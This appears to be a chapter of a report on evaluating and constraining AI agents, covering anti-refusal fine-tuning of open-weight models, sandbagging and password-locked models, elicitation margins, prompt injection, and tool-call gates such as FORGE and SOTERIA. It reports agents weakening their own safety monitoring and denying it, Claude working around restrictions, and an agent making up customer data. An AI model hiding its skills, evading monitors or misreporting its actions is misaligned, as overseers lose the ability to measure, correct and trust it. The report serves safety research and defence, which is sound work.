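### Fine-tuning

Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model and train it further. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), people with harmful aims can fine-tune such a model for their purposes, delete code that blocks harmful uses, or undo its safety training. The developer therefore has to consider what the model could do after others modify it.

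OpenAI tried to estimate how much the capabilities of gpt-oss, an open-weight model, could change after release before it released the model in 2025. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues imitated an attacker with expert knowledge and a budget of millions of dollars (*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025). They first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which cut its refusal rate to nearly zero and left its general abilities intact. They then trained it separately for biology, with a web browser, and for hacking, with 264 practice challenges.

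Scores rose substantially on many biology tests. On one set of questions about biological threats, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the trained version scored higher than human experts. The trained version was still worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement to removing refusals and using the browser.

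Hacking skill barely changed. The trained model's small gain on professional challenges was within the margin of error, and it solved none of the exercises in simulated computer networks without hints. Other methods, such as choosing the best of several proposed actions, added no more than four points. The model had hardly ever refused these tasks, so removing refusals could do little to help. It mostly failed because it managed time poorly, made mistakes with tools and gave up too early, problems that OpenAI's earlier training had already tried to correct.

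OpenAI concluded that the trained versions were generally less capable than its closed model o3, and this contributed to its decision to release the weights. The result covers only one model, from 2025. Wallace and colleagues also say a determined attacker might do better, for reasons including the study's small training sets and simple scaffolds.

Fine-tuning can weaken a model's safeguards even if nobody intends it to. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) warns that common, harmless datasets have had this effect. A bank that fine-tunes a model on old invoices could end up with one that refuses fewer dangerous requests, and testing how well it sorts invoices wouldn't reveal the change. If the model is open-weight, its developer can publish a fix but can't make the bank install it.

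### Scaffolds and measured safety

A new scaffold may also change how safely a model responds. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026), the largest test of this, analysed 60,112 responses from six models, each of which answered directly and in three scaffolds. The questions tested for social bias, false beliefs, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and poor judgement about which requests to refuse.

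ReAct and a scaffold in which a second copy of the model criticises the first each lowered the share of safe answers by only 0.8 percentage points on average. The third scaffold, map-reduce, splits a question into smaller ones, gives each to a separate worker, and combines their answers. It lowered the share of safe answers by 7.3 points, or about one extra unsafe answer in every 14.

The averages hide large differences between models. On the sycophancy questions, map-reduce lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. A safety test of one model in a scaffold is therefore weak evidence about another model in the same scaffold.

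Much of the effect seems to come from the format of the questions. Three of the four tests are multiple-choice, and map-reduce usually drops the answer options when it splits a question. For example, if a user expresses a strong political opinion and asks the model to choose between agreeing and disagreeing, one worker might receive only a request to list arguments for that opinion. The final step receives the original options again, but has to choose one based on essays from workers that didn't have them.

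To measure the effect of format by itself, Gringras gave models the same questions with and without answer options.

| Test | Change in score when the options are removed |
|---|---|
| Sycophancy | +19.6 points |
| Social bias | +4.8 points |
| Facts about AI | −1.0 points (could be chance) |
| General knowledge | −9.2 points |

Changing the format can therefore shift a safety score more than map-reduce did on average. Gringras also tested a scaffold that gave three workers the whole question, including the answer options, and combined their answers. This scaffold had almost no effect. When questions included the options, models passed 772 of 1,100 both with and without it.

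Losing the answer options can't fully explain the drop under map-reduce. Removing them raised the scores for bias and sycophancy, but Opus's sycophancy score fell under map-reduce. Converting the response back into a multiple-choice answer may also contribute. A program can score a multiple-choice answer, but another AI model has to judge a free-form one, so part of the difference between the two formats may come from the judge.

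The near-zero averages for the other two scaffolds don't show that agents in general are as safe as chatbots. The ReAct version had only a calculator, a text search and a notepad, and the models used a tool in fewer than a quarter of its runs. None of the tests involved sending an email or changing a file. ClawsBench included such actions, and the scaffold made a large difference in its results.

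### Do stronger models gain less?

If better models gained less from each improvement, limits based on their measured abilities would become more reliable over time. Some evidence suggests that they do gain less. On the easier GAIA questions, the scaffold made a difference of 25 points for Anthropic's smallest model and 3 for its largest. When Lin and colleagues moved their finished scaffold to other models, DeepSeek V4 Flash gained 10.1 points from a starting score of 52%, while GPT-5.4 gained 2.3 at two other reasoning settings. In McFadyen and colleagues' tests, newer models also benefited less from splitting the same budget among ten separate attempts.

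But on the harder GAIA questions, the largest Anthropic model gained the most. Newer models also made better use of large budgets in McFadyen and colleagues' study. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models stopped improving early, while most of the later ones kept improving. A test with a small fixed budget can therefore underestimate a new model more than it underestimated the old one.

These findings fit together if the gain from a better scaffold depends on the task as well as the model. Opus already answered about 83% of the easier GAIA questions with a simple loop, so a better scaffold could add little. It can add more on difficult tasks that the model can partly do, and a stronger model has more such tasks. If a limit relies on an agent failing at something difficult, it isn't safe to assume that these gains will shrink as models get stronger.

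### Gradual gains and jumps

Scores often rise gradually with more computation. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain was about six points for every tenfold increase in tokens. An assessor who has tested a system at several token budgets can see whether its score is still rising and allow for some further growth.

The jumps came mostly from changes that gave the model something it lacked or removed something that limited it. Developer training turned GPT-4 from a text predictor into a usable agent, and anti-refusal training let gpt-oss use biological knowledge it already had. In ClawsBench, either the skill files or the page of rules alone raised Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 to about 55–60%, and adding the other raised their scores little further. Even a larger computing budget can produce a jump. Of the 23.6 points that Gemini gained in *Claw-Eval*, 21.7 came between the medium and high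 settings.

A system's scores before a jump in capability may not predict the size of the jump. In ClawsBench, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite both scored zero at first, but with the same two additions, Opus scored 24 points higher than Flash-Lite.

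## Limits that rest on what a system cannot do

An AI agent can be safe without a gate if it can't cause the harm in question. Suppose the bank runs its invoice agent on the same network as its payment system. A skilled hacker could break into the payment system, and nothing checks the agent's network traffic. The bank approves the agent anyway because the agent solved only 38 of 100 hacking exercises, and the bank's security staff believe that any agent able to break in would solve more than 60.

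Limits of this kind rest on an inability argument, which Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) describe in *Safety case template for frontier AI* as the claim that a system can't do something harmful "even absent any safeguards". They observe that AI developers at the time relied mostly on such arguments. Their template is for a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) sketches a similar case, but only as an illustration that might not be sound for a real system.

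The bank's argument has three premises:

1. The tests brought out everything the agent can do.
2. The agent in use can do no more than the agent in the tests.
3. Nothing relevant has changed since the tests.

If these are true, and the exercises are a fair substitute for the real payment system, a break-in is beyond the agent's reach.

### From a test score to a real break-in

Goemans and colleagues start from a specific scenario, such as an AI model that helps someone without hacking experience attack a power grid as well as a trained beginner could. Developers then choose exercises that require the same skills, usually capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver must find a hidden piece of text in a computer system. People of different skill levels also attempt the exercises, so developers can tell what a given score means. Developers need to test only the easiest harmful scenarios,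 because a model that fails at those is unlikely to manage harder ones.

The template also lists "defeaters", reasons why a claim might be false despite the evidence. For example, a developer that wants to release a model may pick exercises the model does badly on. Volunteers may not try as hard as real attackers, which would distort the comparison. Some attacks may be so new that no exercise covers them, so developers also have to watch for new attacks after release.

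The bank's figure of 60 could be wrong for any of these reasons. Even if it is right, the bank still has to show that its agent can't score higher.

### Why a test gives only a floor

Solving an exercise shows that the agent can do it, but failing shows only that one attempt failed, and a better prompt or another tool might have worked. The score of 38 is therefore a lower bound on what the agent can do, and the bank needs an upper bound. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) concludes that safeguards have to allow for more capability than the tests found, but that nobody can be certain how much more.

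The problem is worse if the system might hide what it can do. An examiner with normal sight can prove that a person sees colours, because a colour-blind person who claims to see them has to give the same answer for a red card and a green one. But someone who sees colours can pretend to be colour-blind by treating the two cards as identical, so the examiner can't prove that a person is colour-blind.

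In *What Lies Beyond Perception*, Mahran (2026) proves a general version of this for AI models. A model can answer exactly as a less perceptive model would if it can distinguish at least everything its evaluator can. Mahran concludes that a safety case based only on a model's behaviour in tests must assume that the model cooperates.

One reply is to settle for a probable ceiling. In an online discussion, *Why are you sure that effective “evals” can exist even in principle?*, one participant concedes that testers cannot give strict guarantees but thinks they could predict a range of future capability. Developers would treat the model as dangerous if the upper end of the 95% range crossed an agreed level. To use this approach, the bank would need to know how far above 38 its agent's real capability might be.

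### The elicitation gap

Part of the elicitation gap exists on the day of the test, because testers miss capabilities they could have found with available methods. The rest appears later, as people develop better methods. More work by the testers can reduce the first part but not the second, because they can't test with scaffolds that haven't been written yet.

The choice among existing scaffolds can make a large difference to what a model can do. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of a set of programming problems in a simple scaffold, compared with 62.2% in the best public scaffold known to use that model.

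Goemans and colleagues give two explanations for a score that is too low. Either the testers didn't try hard enough, or the model deliberately underperformed, which researchers call sandbagging.

The answer to the first problem is to keep looking for improvements until they become rare. METR's (2024) guidelines for doing this distinguish "spurious" failures, such as a refusal or a bug that cuts off the instructions, from "real" ones, such as faulty reasoning about a difficult concept. Under the guidelines, testers should fix spurious failures and repeat the run, or count it as a success. They should try to fix real failures on a separate set of practice tasks, but not correct any that remain in the final test. If the bank's agent first solved 33 exercises and failed five others because of refusals or bugs, its score would become 38. METR called these guidelines informed guesses and had not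 yet tested them in a full evaluation.

How hard testers must try depends on who might misuse the system. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* gives the example of 100 full-time contractors who look for ways to misuse a model. They probably have more time and skill than all the lone terrorists who might try the same, so if the contractors fail, that is good evidence that the terrorists would too. No team can stand in for everyone who does AI research, though. Developers also need to say what resources they expect attackers to have. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer 75% on this criterion because its framework named methods such as fine-tuning but lacked details such as the amount of computing power.

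### Models trained to hide a skill

Researchers can measure how much testers miss if they know beforehand what a model can do. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models to hide a skill behind a password. Each model performs as well as it can when its prompt contains the password, and otherwise imitates a much weaker model. The researchers tried to recover the skill without the password, then compared the model's score with its score when given the password.

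Fine-tuning on correct solutions worked well. For programming and maths, one worked solution was often enough to recover most of the hidden skill. Multiple-choice questions required a few hundred examples, perhaps because each answer contains so little information. Mahran's proof doesn't rule out this recovery, because fine-tuning changes the weights and so produces a different model, which may no longer have any hidden skills.

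The results were worse without good solutions to learn from. When Greenblatt and colleagues trained the locked model on solutions from a weaker model, it did better than that model but often remained far below the score it reached with the password. Rewarding the locked model for correct answers recovered most of its programming skill but worked poorly for maths, because it rarely produced a correct answer to reward. Testers could face the same difficulty with a model whose hidden skill is greater than their own, since they couldn't write good solutions for it.

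The UK's AI Security Institute and its partners then tested whether people could tell which models had been trained to underperform on certain tests (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025, *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*). One team prepared five models, trained two of them to underperform, and gave some models odd habits, such as using double negatives, to mislead the other team.

The second team spent up to 160 hours of staff time reading the models' answers, trying different prompts and measuring activity inside the networks. It classified only one of the five models correctly, wrongly concluding that all three honest models were hiding a skill and missing one of the two that were. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models, it classified two correctly, which is still slightly worse than guessing.

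Fine-tuning on a single correct solution recovered the hidden skills of both models, although the team ran out of time to try it on one of them during the contest. But it also improved some of the honest models, in one case by 10 points on science questions, so the testers couldn't tell whether an improvement came from hidden skill or ordinary learning.

This confusion matters less for an inability argument, because the bank needs a ceiling and can use the highest score however the agent reached it. The method may overestimate what an agent was hiding. One password-locked model gained about 35 points on hacking challenges after training, but only 13 when given the password.

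Testers need to look for the right skill. When a model hid only one skill, training it on a different task didn't reliably recover that skill, and training a model not to refuse requests recovered nothing. OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss began with the same kind of anti-refusal training, so the later training on biology and hacking was important.

Those locked models had no special defences against being trained. In *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) built a locked model with such defences. It looks for security flaws in code but does not report flaws that a weaker model would probably miss. Before this training, the model reported 71% of those difficult flaws.

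A password-locked model built for comparison reported 39% of them after ten rounds of questioning by another AI and 61% after brief training on a weaker model's answers. The new model reported none after the questioning and 8% after the training, so a tester who tried only these methods would have greatly underestimated it.

Its resistance had limits. After eight times the standard amount of training on unrelated conversations, it reported 40% of the difficult flaws. It also described the flaws in its private reasoning, so anyone allowed to read that reasoning could have caught it. Finke and colleagues expect that future models may be able to work out such answers without writing them down.

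Some researchers are looking for hidden skills inside the network instead. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) describes a method that doesn't require the password. Writing the beginning of a locked model's answer for it is enough to recover part of the skill. The method compares the model's internal activity with and without that beginning, which helps locate the parts of the network involved in hiding the skill.

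All these researchers trained their models to hide skills, so the experiments don't show how often a model would do so without that training. In 2024, Goemans and colleagues thought it very unlikely that the leading models were capable of such deception. By October 2026, Finke and colleagues could cite models that had escaped from their test environments and misled the people overseeing them. The bank now has more reason to fine-tune its agent on hacking before trusting a low score.

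### Differences between the tested and the deployed agent

Even an accurate score describes only the setup the testers used. *Frontier Lag* (2026) argues that a claim about a model's capabilities is a claim about a testing configuration unless it specifies how the testers elicited them. The bank's testers may have stopped each exercise after an hour, while the deployed agent can work all night. Extra computation kept helping in McFadyen and colleagues' hacking tests. The real network may also allow an approach the exercises excluded.

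The best reply is to test the agent in a stronger configuration than the one used at work, and then enforce the weaker one. The bank could give the agent hacking tools and 50 million tokens per test exercise, then allow it 5 million tokens and no hacking tools at work. A simple gate can count tokens and block tools even if it can't recognise a break-in. The limit still depends on the model's measured weakness, but the gate keeps the agent in a configuration that the measurement covers.

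A setup with more parts isn't always stronger, as Starace found with Claude Haiku 4.5. METR advises testers to use whichever version of an agent scores highest.

Developers of open-weight models can't give this reply, because they can't restrict what other people do with the weights. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) recommends that they do their elicitation testing before release and publish the results as a lower bound, along with their methods, so that others know what nobody has tested.

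### Changes after the tests

Redwood Research bases its analysis on stationary deployments, in which the model and its surroundings stay the same. The bank's deployment isn't stationary, because its staff update the scaffold and researchers publish new methods. The limit of 60 can change too. If the bank installs payment software with an obvious weakness, an agent that can solve 50 exercises may be able to break in, even though nobody has changed the agent.

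Redwood Research proposes treating a changing deployment as a series of fixed ones and repeating the tests as conditions change, using the methods available at the time. Goemans and colleagues suggest that developers follow public rankings of AI agents to learn of new methods. They also want written procedures for revising the safety case and for taking the system offline quickly.

This works only if someone notices the change and can act on it. People who find a better method may keep it secret. A company may be reluctant to withdraw a profitable product, and nobody can recall weights that others have downloaded. Even a careful operator relies on an old score between tests.

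### Calculating a safety margin

The bank can allow for this by requiring a distance between the measured score and the limit. The condition is

measured score + elicitation gap + rate of gain × (time between tests + time to react) ≤ limit.

In this formula, the elicitation gap includes only the capabilities that testers missed on the day of the test. Any capabilities that better methods add later count toward the rate of gain.

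The formula has to include both the time between tests and the time the bank takes to restrict the agent. In the worst case, the agent starts improving immediately after a test, the bank discovers this at the next test, and the agent keeps improving until the bank has restricted it. The car's switching distance has two parts for the same reason.

Suppose the bank believes that its testers missed 10 points and that new methods add 2 points a month. It tests every six months and needs one month to react. The highest score the agent might reach is then

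38 + 10 + 2 × (6 + 1) = 62,

which is over the limit of 60. After the bank subtracts 38 and 10 from the limit, 12 points remain, or six months of gains at 2 points a month. One of those months is for reacting, so the bank has to test at least every five months.

The answer is sensitive to each of the estimates:

| Change to the example | Longest time between tests |
|---|---|
| None | 5 months |
| Reacting takes three months | 3 months |
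| The testers missed 15 points | 2.5 months |
| New methods add 4 points a month | 2 months |
| The agent scores 48 | No time left |

If the original estimates are right, the agent will score 48 after five months. Even if the bank starts to react that day, the agent could reach 60 by the time the bank has finished. The bank can use the month to install a gate or withdraw the agent, but it can't renew the approval on the same grounds.

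### Why a jump defeats a margin based on a rate

An average rate describes steady progress well but can hide a jump. Suppose new methods add nothing for eleven months, and then a new tool adds 24 points in a single day in the twelfth. The average is still 2 points a month, but if the tool arrives the day after a test, the agent's real capability could go from 48 to 72 overnight. Testing every five months, or even every month, would not detect the jump until the next test, and the agent could break into the payment system before then.

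Such jumps happen, and earlier scores may not predict them. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, jumped from 0% to 63% on Li and colleagues' office tasks.

The bank could add the largest plausible jump to the formula, in the same way that RSimplex requires a known limit on how much a failure can change the dynamics. To allow for a 24-point jump and still test every six months, it could approve only an agent that scores 12 or less:

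12 + 10 + 24 + 2 × (6 + 1) = 60.

Few useful agents might qualify, and the bank would still have to know how large a jump could be.

For changes that the bank makes itself, it does better to test the agent with the new tool before connecting it. The measured score then includes any jump in capability, so no margin is necessary. The bank can't run this test for a tool that another department connects without telling anyone, or for a technique that an attacker discovers. If one such change could take the agent past the limit, the bank needs a gate.

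### How much margin to leave

Proposals for safety margins mostly explain why developers need a margin, not how large it should be. Davidson and colleagues recommend testing a model with the best available enhancements and then adding a buffer for future ones. They think the buffer could be smaller if developers keep monitoring the model's dangerous capabilities after release. METR recommended a margin to cover improvements the developer makes before the next tests and improvements reckless or malicious outsiders make, especially if they steal the weights. Goemans and colleagues suggest setting the limit itself conservatively.

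Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes how developers express a buffer either in months or in effective compute, which combines the amount of computation used in training with the efficiency of the methods. In both cases, the developer chooses a test result that should mean the model is still that far from the dangerous level.

A buffer measured in effective compute is poorly suited to changes after deployment. A new scaffold uses no training compute, so an agent could become much more capable without using up any of the buffer. A buffer measured in months covers scaffolds, but only if somebody knows how much more capable an agent can become in a month.

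METR's guidelines include a way to check testers' margin against experience. Testers must declare that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically and that they consider their margin sufficient. Another team later tries to beat their result, and testers compare the capability they predicted with what agents achieve. If the bank did this for several agents and found that its testers had underestimated capability by as much as 15 points, it would have reason to use 15 instead of 10 in the formula.

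### Forecasts of elicitation gains

Forecasters have had some success in predicting the scores of new models. Pimpale and colleagues tested six methods on past results for 38 models. The method they chose uses a model's release date to predict its rating by chatbot users, then uses that rating to predict its test score. Its typical error for the leading models was about 9.5 percentage points, which would be nearly as large as the bank's whole allowance of 12 points for future gains.

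In February 2025 they used this method to forecast how agents would perform in January 2026:

| Test | Simple scaffold | Best scaffolds |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Verified (programming) | 54% | 87% |
| Cybench (hacking) | 55% | 66% |

The difference between the columns is a forecast of the elicitation gap. It is 33 points for programming but only 11 for hacking, which Pimpale and colleagues think is probably because people had put far less effort into scaffolds for hacking. A bank that used 11 points as its elicitation gap could therefore underestimate how much better scaffolds would add. The forecasts also left out the effect of giving agents more computation.

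The bank's formula requires a different forecast of how quickly an unchanged model will become more capable as its tools and scaffolds improve. Two researchers who sign as Eli and Joel attempted this for SaferAI, an AI risk assessment organisation. They extended Davidson and colleagues' data on compute-equivalent gains to estimate a trend over time, but concluded that the data were insufficient. They called for experiments on how well different enhancements combine, and for direct measurements on tasks related to dangerous capabilities.

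Researchers also disagree about whether the gap is growing. A commenter on *We are likely in an AI overhang and this is bad* argues that it has shrunk or held steady since GPT-4, because developers now train models extensively by rewarding success on tasks, which should already bring out much of what a model can do on similar tasks. But on Starace's harder questions, the most capable Anthropic model gained the most from a better scaffold.

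The same commenter proposes a rough way to estimate the gap for tasks that are harder to train on. Testers would assume that, with better elicitation, the model could do as well on these tasks as on those its developer trained it for. Suppose the bank's agent scores 38 on the hacking exercises but 55 on similarly difficult programming problems, which its developer used in training. The bank would then set the elicitation gap at 17 points instead of 10 and have to test every six weeks.

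## Building a gate for a language-model agent

According to Wan and colleagues' theorem, a gate needs evidence of the system's state, a set of actions known to be safe in that state, a fallback, and sole control of the system's route to the outside world. A gate for an agent that works through software and text can have all four for one task but not for the next.

### What the gate needs

A spending cap is easy to check because the gate only has to add up the orders it has admitted. An airline's cancellation rule can be harder. The gate can look up when the customer booked and whether the flight has left, but if the insurance covers only illness, the gate may have only the customer's word that illness is the reason for cancelling.

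It is easy to limit an agent to safe actions when it has a read-only database account, because no query it writes can change a record. This is much harder when the agent can run arbitrary code. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) points out that enforcement typically relies on a fixed set of actions, such as the requests a program accepts, while agents turn broad instructions directly into low-level commands. A rule about refunds is difficult to apply to a script that edits a file of account balances, so engineers have to rely on a sandbox instead.

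Advice to a person is even harder to gate, because every sentence is an action whose effect depends on who reads it. The agent can also act through the reader, whom the gate doesn't control. For example, a spending cap holds if suppliers accept orders only from the gate and the agent has no card number, but it fails if the agent can persuade a colleague to place the order.

### When stopping isn't safe

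If a gate refuses a database query, the agent can stop, because nothing has happened yet. But suppose a traveller asks an agent to move her from a morning flight to an afternoon one. The agent cancels the morning seat, then tries to pay for the new one with two travel certificates. The airline allows only one per booking, so the gate refuses the payment. If the agent stops there, the traveller has no flight, and someone else may already have her old seat.

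The gate correctly blocked the payment, but it should have intervened before the cancellation, just as the car's gate brakes while there is still room to stop. A gate that checks only whether the policy allows a cancellation, and not whether the fallback could still handle the resulting situation, will intervene too late.

The trouble arises because the cancellation is irreversible. Designers can often avoid such steps by having the agent book the new seat before giving up the old one, save an email as a draft, or move files to a bin that empties after 30 days. For some jobs, though, stopping at any point is harmful. An agent that reorders medicine for a hospital ward, for example, needs a person or a simpler program as its fallback to continue the work.

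### Checking tool calls against written rules

Several research groups have built gates that check an agent's tool calls against written rules. Many of them use τ²-bench, a simulated customer-service test in which an agent must follow an airline's or a shop's policy. The airline's tools carry out any well-formed request, even one the policy forbids. *Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) found that 78% of a small model's failures there left the database wrong without producing an error message.

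FORGE, which Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026) present in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, decides on an action by looking at what led to it:

1. FORGE records each message, tool call and result, and links it to the earlier events that may have influenced it.
2. When the agent proposes an action, FORGE holds it back and collects the facts about the action, the user's identity and the linked events.
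3. A program compares these facts with rules in Datalog, a logic language in which such checks always finish with a definite answer.
4. FORGE releases the action or blocks it and tells the agent why. A rule that forbids an action overrides any rule that allows it.

Suppose an agent is asked to summarise a supplier's document and email the summary. The document contains a hidden instruction to send the company's secrets to an outsider, an attack called prompt injection. One FORGE rule blocks an email to an outsider if both an untrusted document and a sensitive file may have influenced it. Other emails still go through. In a small test, an agent with only a written warning leaked the secrets in all five runs, while an agent gated by FORGE never did.

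On τ²-bench, Palumbo and colleagues tested FORGE with three leading models. Average success rose from 74.7% to 81.5% on the airline tasks and from 86.3% to 87.4% on the shop tasks, though Gemini 3.1 Pro's success rate on the airline tasks fell slightly. FORGE's guarantee holds only if every relevant action passes through the monitor and the recorded facts are accurate. An agent that opens a raw network connection, for example, bypasses the monitor.

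### Turning a policy into rules

Someone has to translate the written policy into rules. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) uses a language model to draft the rules and a fixed program to check them. The shop's policy said to verify the customer's identity first, and the model drafted a rule that blocked every tool until that was done, including the two tools that verify identity. Of 79 draft rules for the airline, 29 had structural faults. Ten rules remained after repairs, rejections and the merging of duplicates.

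A rule can also work as written and still be wrong. A telephone company's instruction was to check that a bill is overdue before requesting payment, but the model turned it into a ban on requesting payment while a bill is overdue. Yu and colleagues caught the error by replaying old conversations. The rule would have refused 47 of the 49 payment requests in successful runs.

They then kept the ten airline rules and replaced the agent's model, which directly tests whether a limit still holds when the controller changes. Without the gate, 66% of the changes Gemma 4 26B made to the database broke the policy, as did 87% of those by Llama 3.3 70B. With the gate, the rates fell to 2.6% and 7.1%. Llama's 7.1% represents only two changes out of 28, because the gate blocked 250 other attempts.

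Safety still depends on the model wherever the rules miss a danger, and there the new model did make a difference. The rules for a bank allowed payments to anyone already in the account's history, so hidden instructions could still trigger such payments. They did so in 2.8% of attacked runs with Gemma and 7.9% with Llama. In one task where the user had only asked a question, Llama sent four payments of $10,000 each.

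Yu and colleagues also measured how much the gate reduced Gemma's usefulness as an agent. They used AgentDojo, a test that plants hidden instructions in the material an agent reads.

| Type of work | Successful attacks, no gate | Successful attacks, gate | Ordinary tasks completed, no gate | Ordinary tasks completed, gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 46.5% | 0% | 79.2% | 70.8% |
| Travel | 10.0% | 3.6% | 75.0% | 70.0% |
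| Office work | 7.3% | 0% | 87.5% | 65.0% |
| Slack messaging | 70.5% | 0% | 90.5% | 14.3% |

Four of the five attacks that succeeded in the travel tests only required the agent to recommend a place in its reply, which no rule on tool calls can prevent.

The gate made the Slack agent almost useless because it refused to act on any target the user hadn't named. A typical Slack task is to summarise an article a colleague posted and send it to the team. The gate can't distinguish the colleague's link from one planted by an attacker, so the distinguishability in Wan and colleagues' inequality is zero, and a gate that never makes an error must refuse every such request. Better rules would help only if they used additional evidence, such as the user's confirmation of each link.

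### Planning before acting

*SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) makes the agent write a complete plan before it uses any tool. An automated proof program then checks that every tool call has valid inputs, that the plan can't get stuck, and that no route through it breaks the policy. While the agent works, a monitor also checks each call, because the agent may depart from the plan or the proof may be incomplete.

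Planning helps with rules that require an action. If an agent must read a file back after writing it, a gate that can only block calls cannot make it do so. SOTERIA checks in advance that every successful route through the plan includes the required read. When the monitor blocks a call, the agent can return to the plan for another route.

He and colleagues recorded no violations across 207 tasks and four models. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 88% of the airline tasks with SOTERIA, compared with 56% with the best rival method. But SOTERIA cost about $0.80 per task, compared with $0.32 without protection. On longer tasks with files and documents, none of the four models completed more than 19%.

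The record of no violations shows that the monitor works, but not that its rules are complete. He et al. counted violations of the same rules the monitor enforces, and corrected or added some of those rules while auditing the results. Yu et al. measured violations against a separate, hand-written set of rules, which revealed gaps. *ToolGuardian* (2026) likewise warns that a gate can be perfectly consistent and still enforce an incomplete policy.

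Hand-written rules can be wrong too. Reddy and colleagues wrote four gates for the airline, which raised a small model's success rate from 29.6% to 42.0%. The gate for cancellations was right in all 161 of its refusals, but another gate was right in only 5% of its refusals. To avoid further false refusals, they let an action through if a gate crashes. A safety guarantee requires blocking the action instead, as the system described in *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) does when its checker fails. The same paper warns that developers disable protections that are too strict, much as pilots might turn off a ground-avoidance system that pulls up too often.

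### What happens after a refusal

A refusal prevents a violation but doesn't complete the task. In *The Verifier Tax*, Sah, Sah and colleagues (March 2026) studied what agents do after a refusal. They ran two small open-weight models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B, 2,970 times on τ-bench, the forerunner of τ²-bench. In some versions, the same model planned each step, proposed an action and judged the proposal. The agent could revise a rejected proposal.

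On the shop tasks, GPT-OSS-20B intercepted 94% of its own rule-breaking proposals. Yet neither model, in any version, completed more than 5.3% of tasks without a violation. Sah and colleagues report that recovery after a refusal ranged from about 21% for GPT-OSS-20B on simpler tasks to almost zero on the shop tasks.

These figures reflect the models more than the refusals. The agents completed only 21.3% of tasks in runs with no refusals or software errors, compared with 18.7% in runs with refusals but no software errors. The zero for GPT-OSS-20B on the shop tasks is based on only three safety refusals. More capable models seem to recover from refusals much better. On the airline tasks where FORGE blocked at least one action, the leading models' success rate was 31 points higher than without FORGE.

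The "tax" is the extra computation. The versions with a verifier used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens as the plain agent, although part of the increase came from the added planning step. Fixed rules added much less overhead. On τ²-bench, FORGE typically made each decision in under a millisecond and added less than 7% to the running time.

After three refusals in a row, Sah and colleagues' system carried out the agent's last proposal anyway, so that the run could continue. This violates the no-bypass rule, because an agent could get a forbidden action through by repeating it. The override happened in only 28 runs, but a guarantee for every controller can't assume that an agent will stop proposing forbidden actions after it is refused.

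The most common violation was making up information. When one customer hesitated to share personal details, the agent entered "John Doe" and the postcode 12345, and the system accepted them. Sah and colleagues recommend a fixed check that every identifier came from an earlier tool result, which would have blocked this entry without evaluating the agent's reasoning.

### A second model as judge

A language model can judge things hard to put into a fixed rule, such as whether an email is misleading, but its error rate may depend on the agent it judges. A judge that wrongly approves 2% of one agent's harmful emails may approve far more from an agent that writes more convincingly. Retries raise the risk further if the judge considers each proposal separately.

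Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues (2026) add in *GURU* that a model can be confidently wrong about unfamiliar situations, and that a judge often has similar training to the agent and shares its blind spots. Tests by He et al. give some support to this. They compared several kinds of protection on 50 airline tasks, using the same model as agent and judge. The table shows the share of tasks without a violation.

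| Model | No protection | Model as judge | AgentSpec (fixed rules) | SOTERIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 64% | 76% | 84% | 100% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 58% | 62% | 76% | 100% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 58% | 60% | 62% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 82% | 82% | 86% | 100% |

The judge helped GPT-5.4-mini but made no difference to Opus, possibly because Opus, as the judge, approved the mistakes it had already made as the agent. The experiment can't settle this, because the agent and judge changed together. To test this, researchers would have to keep the same judge and vary the agent.

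AgentSpec's results also varied from model to model, even though its rules are fixed. For a limit to hold when the model changes, fixed rules must also cover every violation that any model might attempt.

An operator can safely combine the fixed rules with the judge by letting the judge refuse actions that the rules allow, but never approve actions that the rules forbid.

### Agents that can reach their own safeguards

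The no-bypass rule also requires that the agent can't alter the gate. Palumbo and colleagues' guarantee explicitly excludes policies that let an agent change the rules or the monitor. Tampering is a realistic concern for an agent that maintains servers, since the gate may run on one of them.

In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that agents running on its models had weakened its internal safety monitoring while carrying out tasks. One agent then denied doing so, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). The agents had taken routine instructions as permission, so a bypass doesn't require an attacker or a hostile instruction. Because an agent may deny what it did, a gate shouldn't rely on the agent's account of its actions. NOMOS takes its facts only from tool results and the user's messages.

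Operators may not notice a bypass for a long time. Earlier that month, OpenAI disclosed four other incidents involving financial, medical and government data. It rated two of them "critical" but hadn't discovered or disclosed them until months after they happened (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*). A log that shows no bypass is therefore weak evidence that no other channel exists.

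Anthropic also reported in October that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites during tests and internal use. In most of these cases, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic considered the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. The suspension removed the access itself, so it didn't depend on Claude obeying a restriction.

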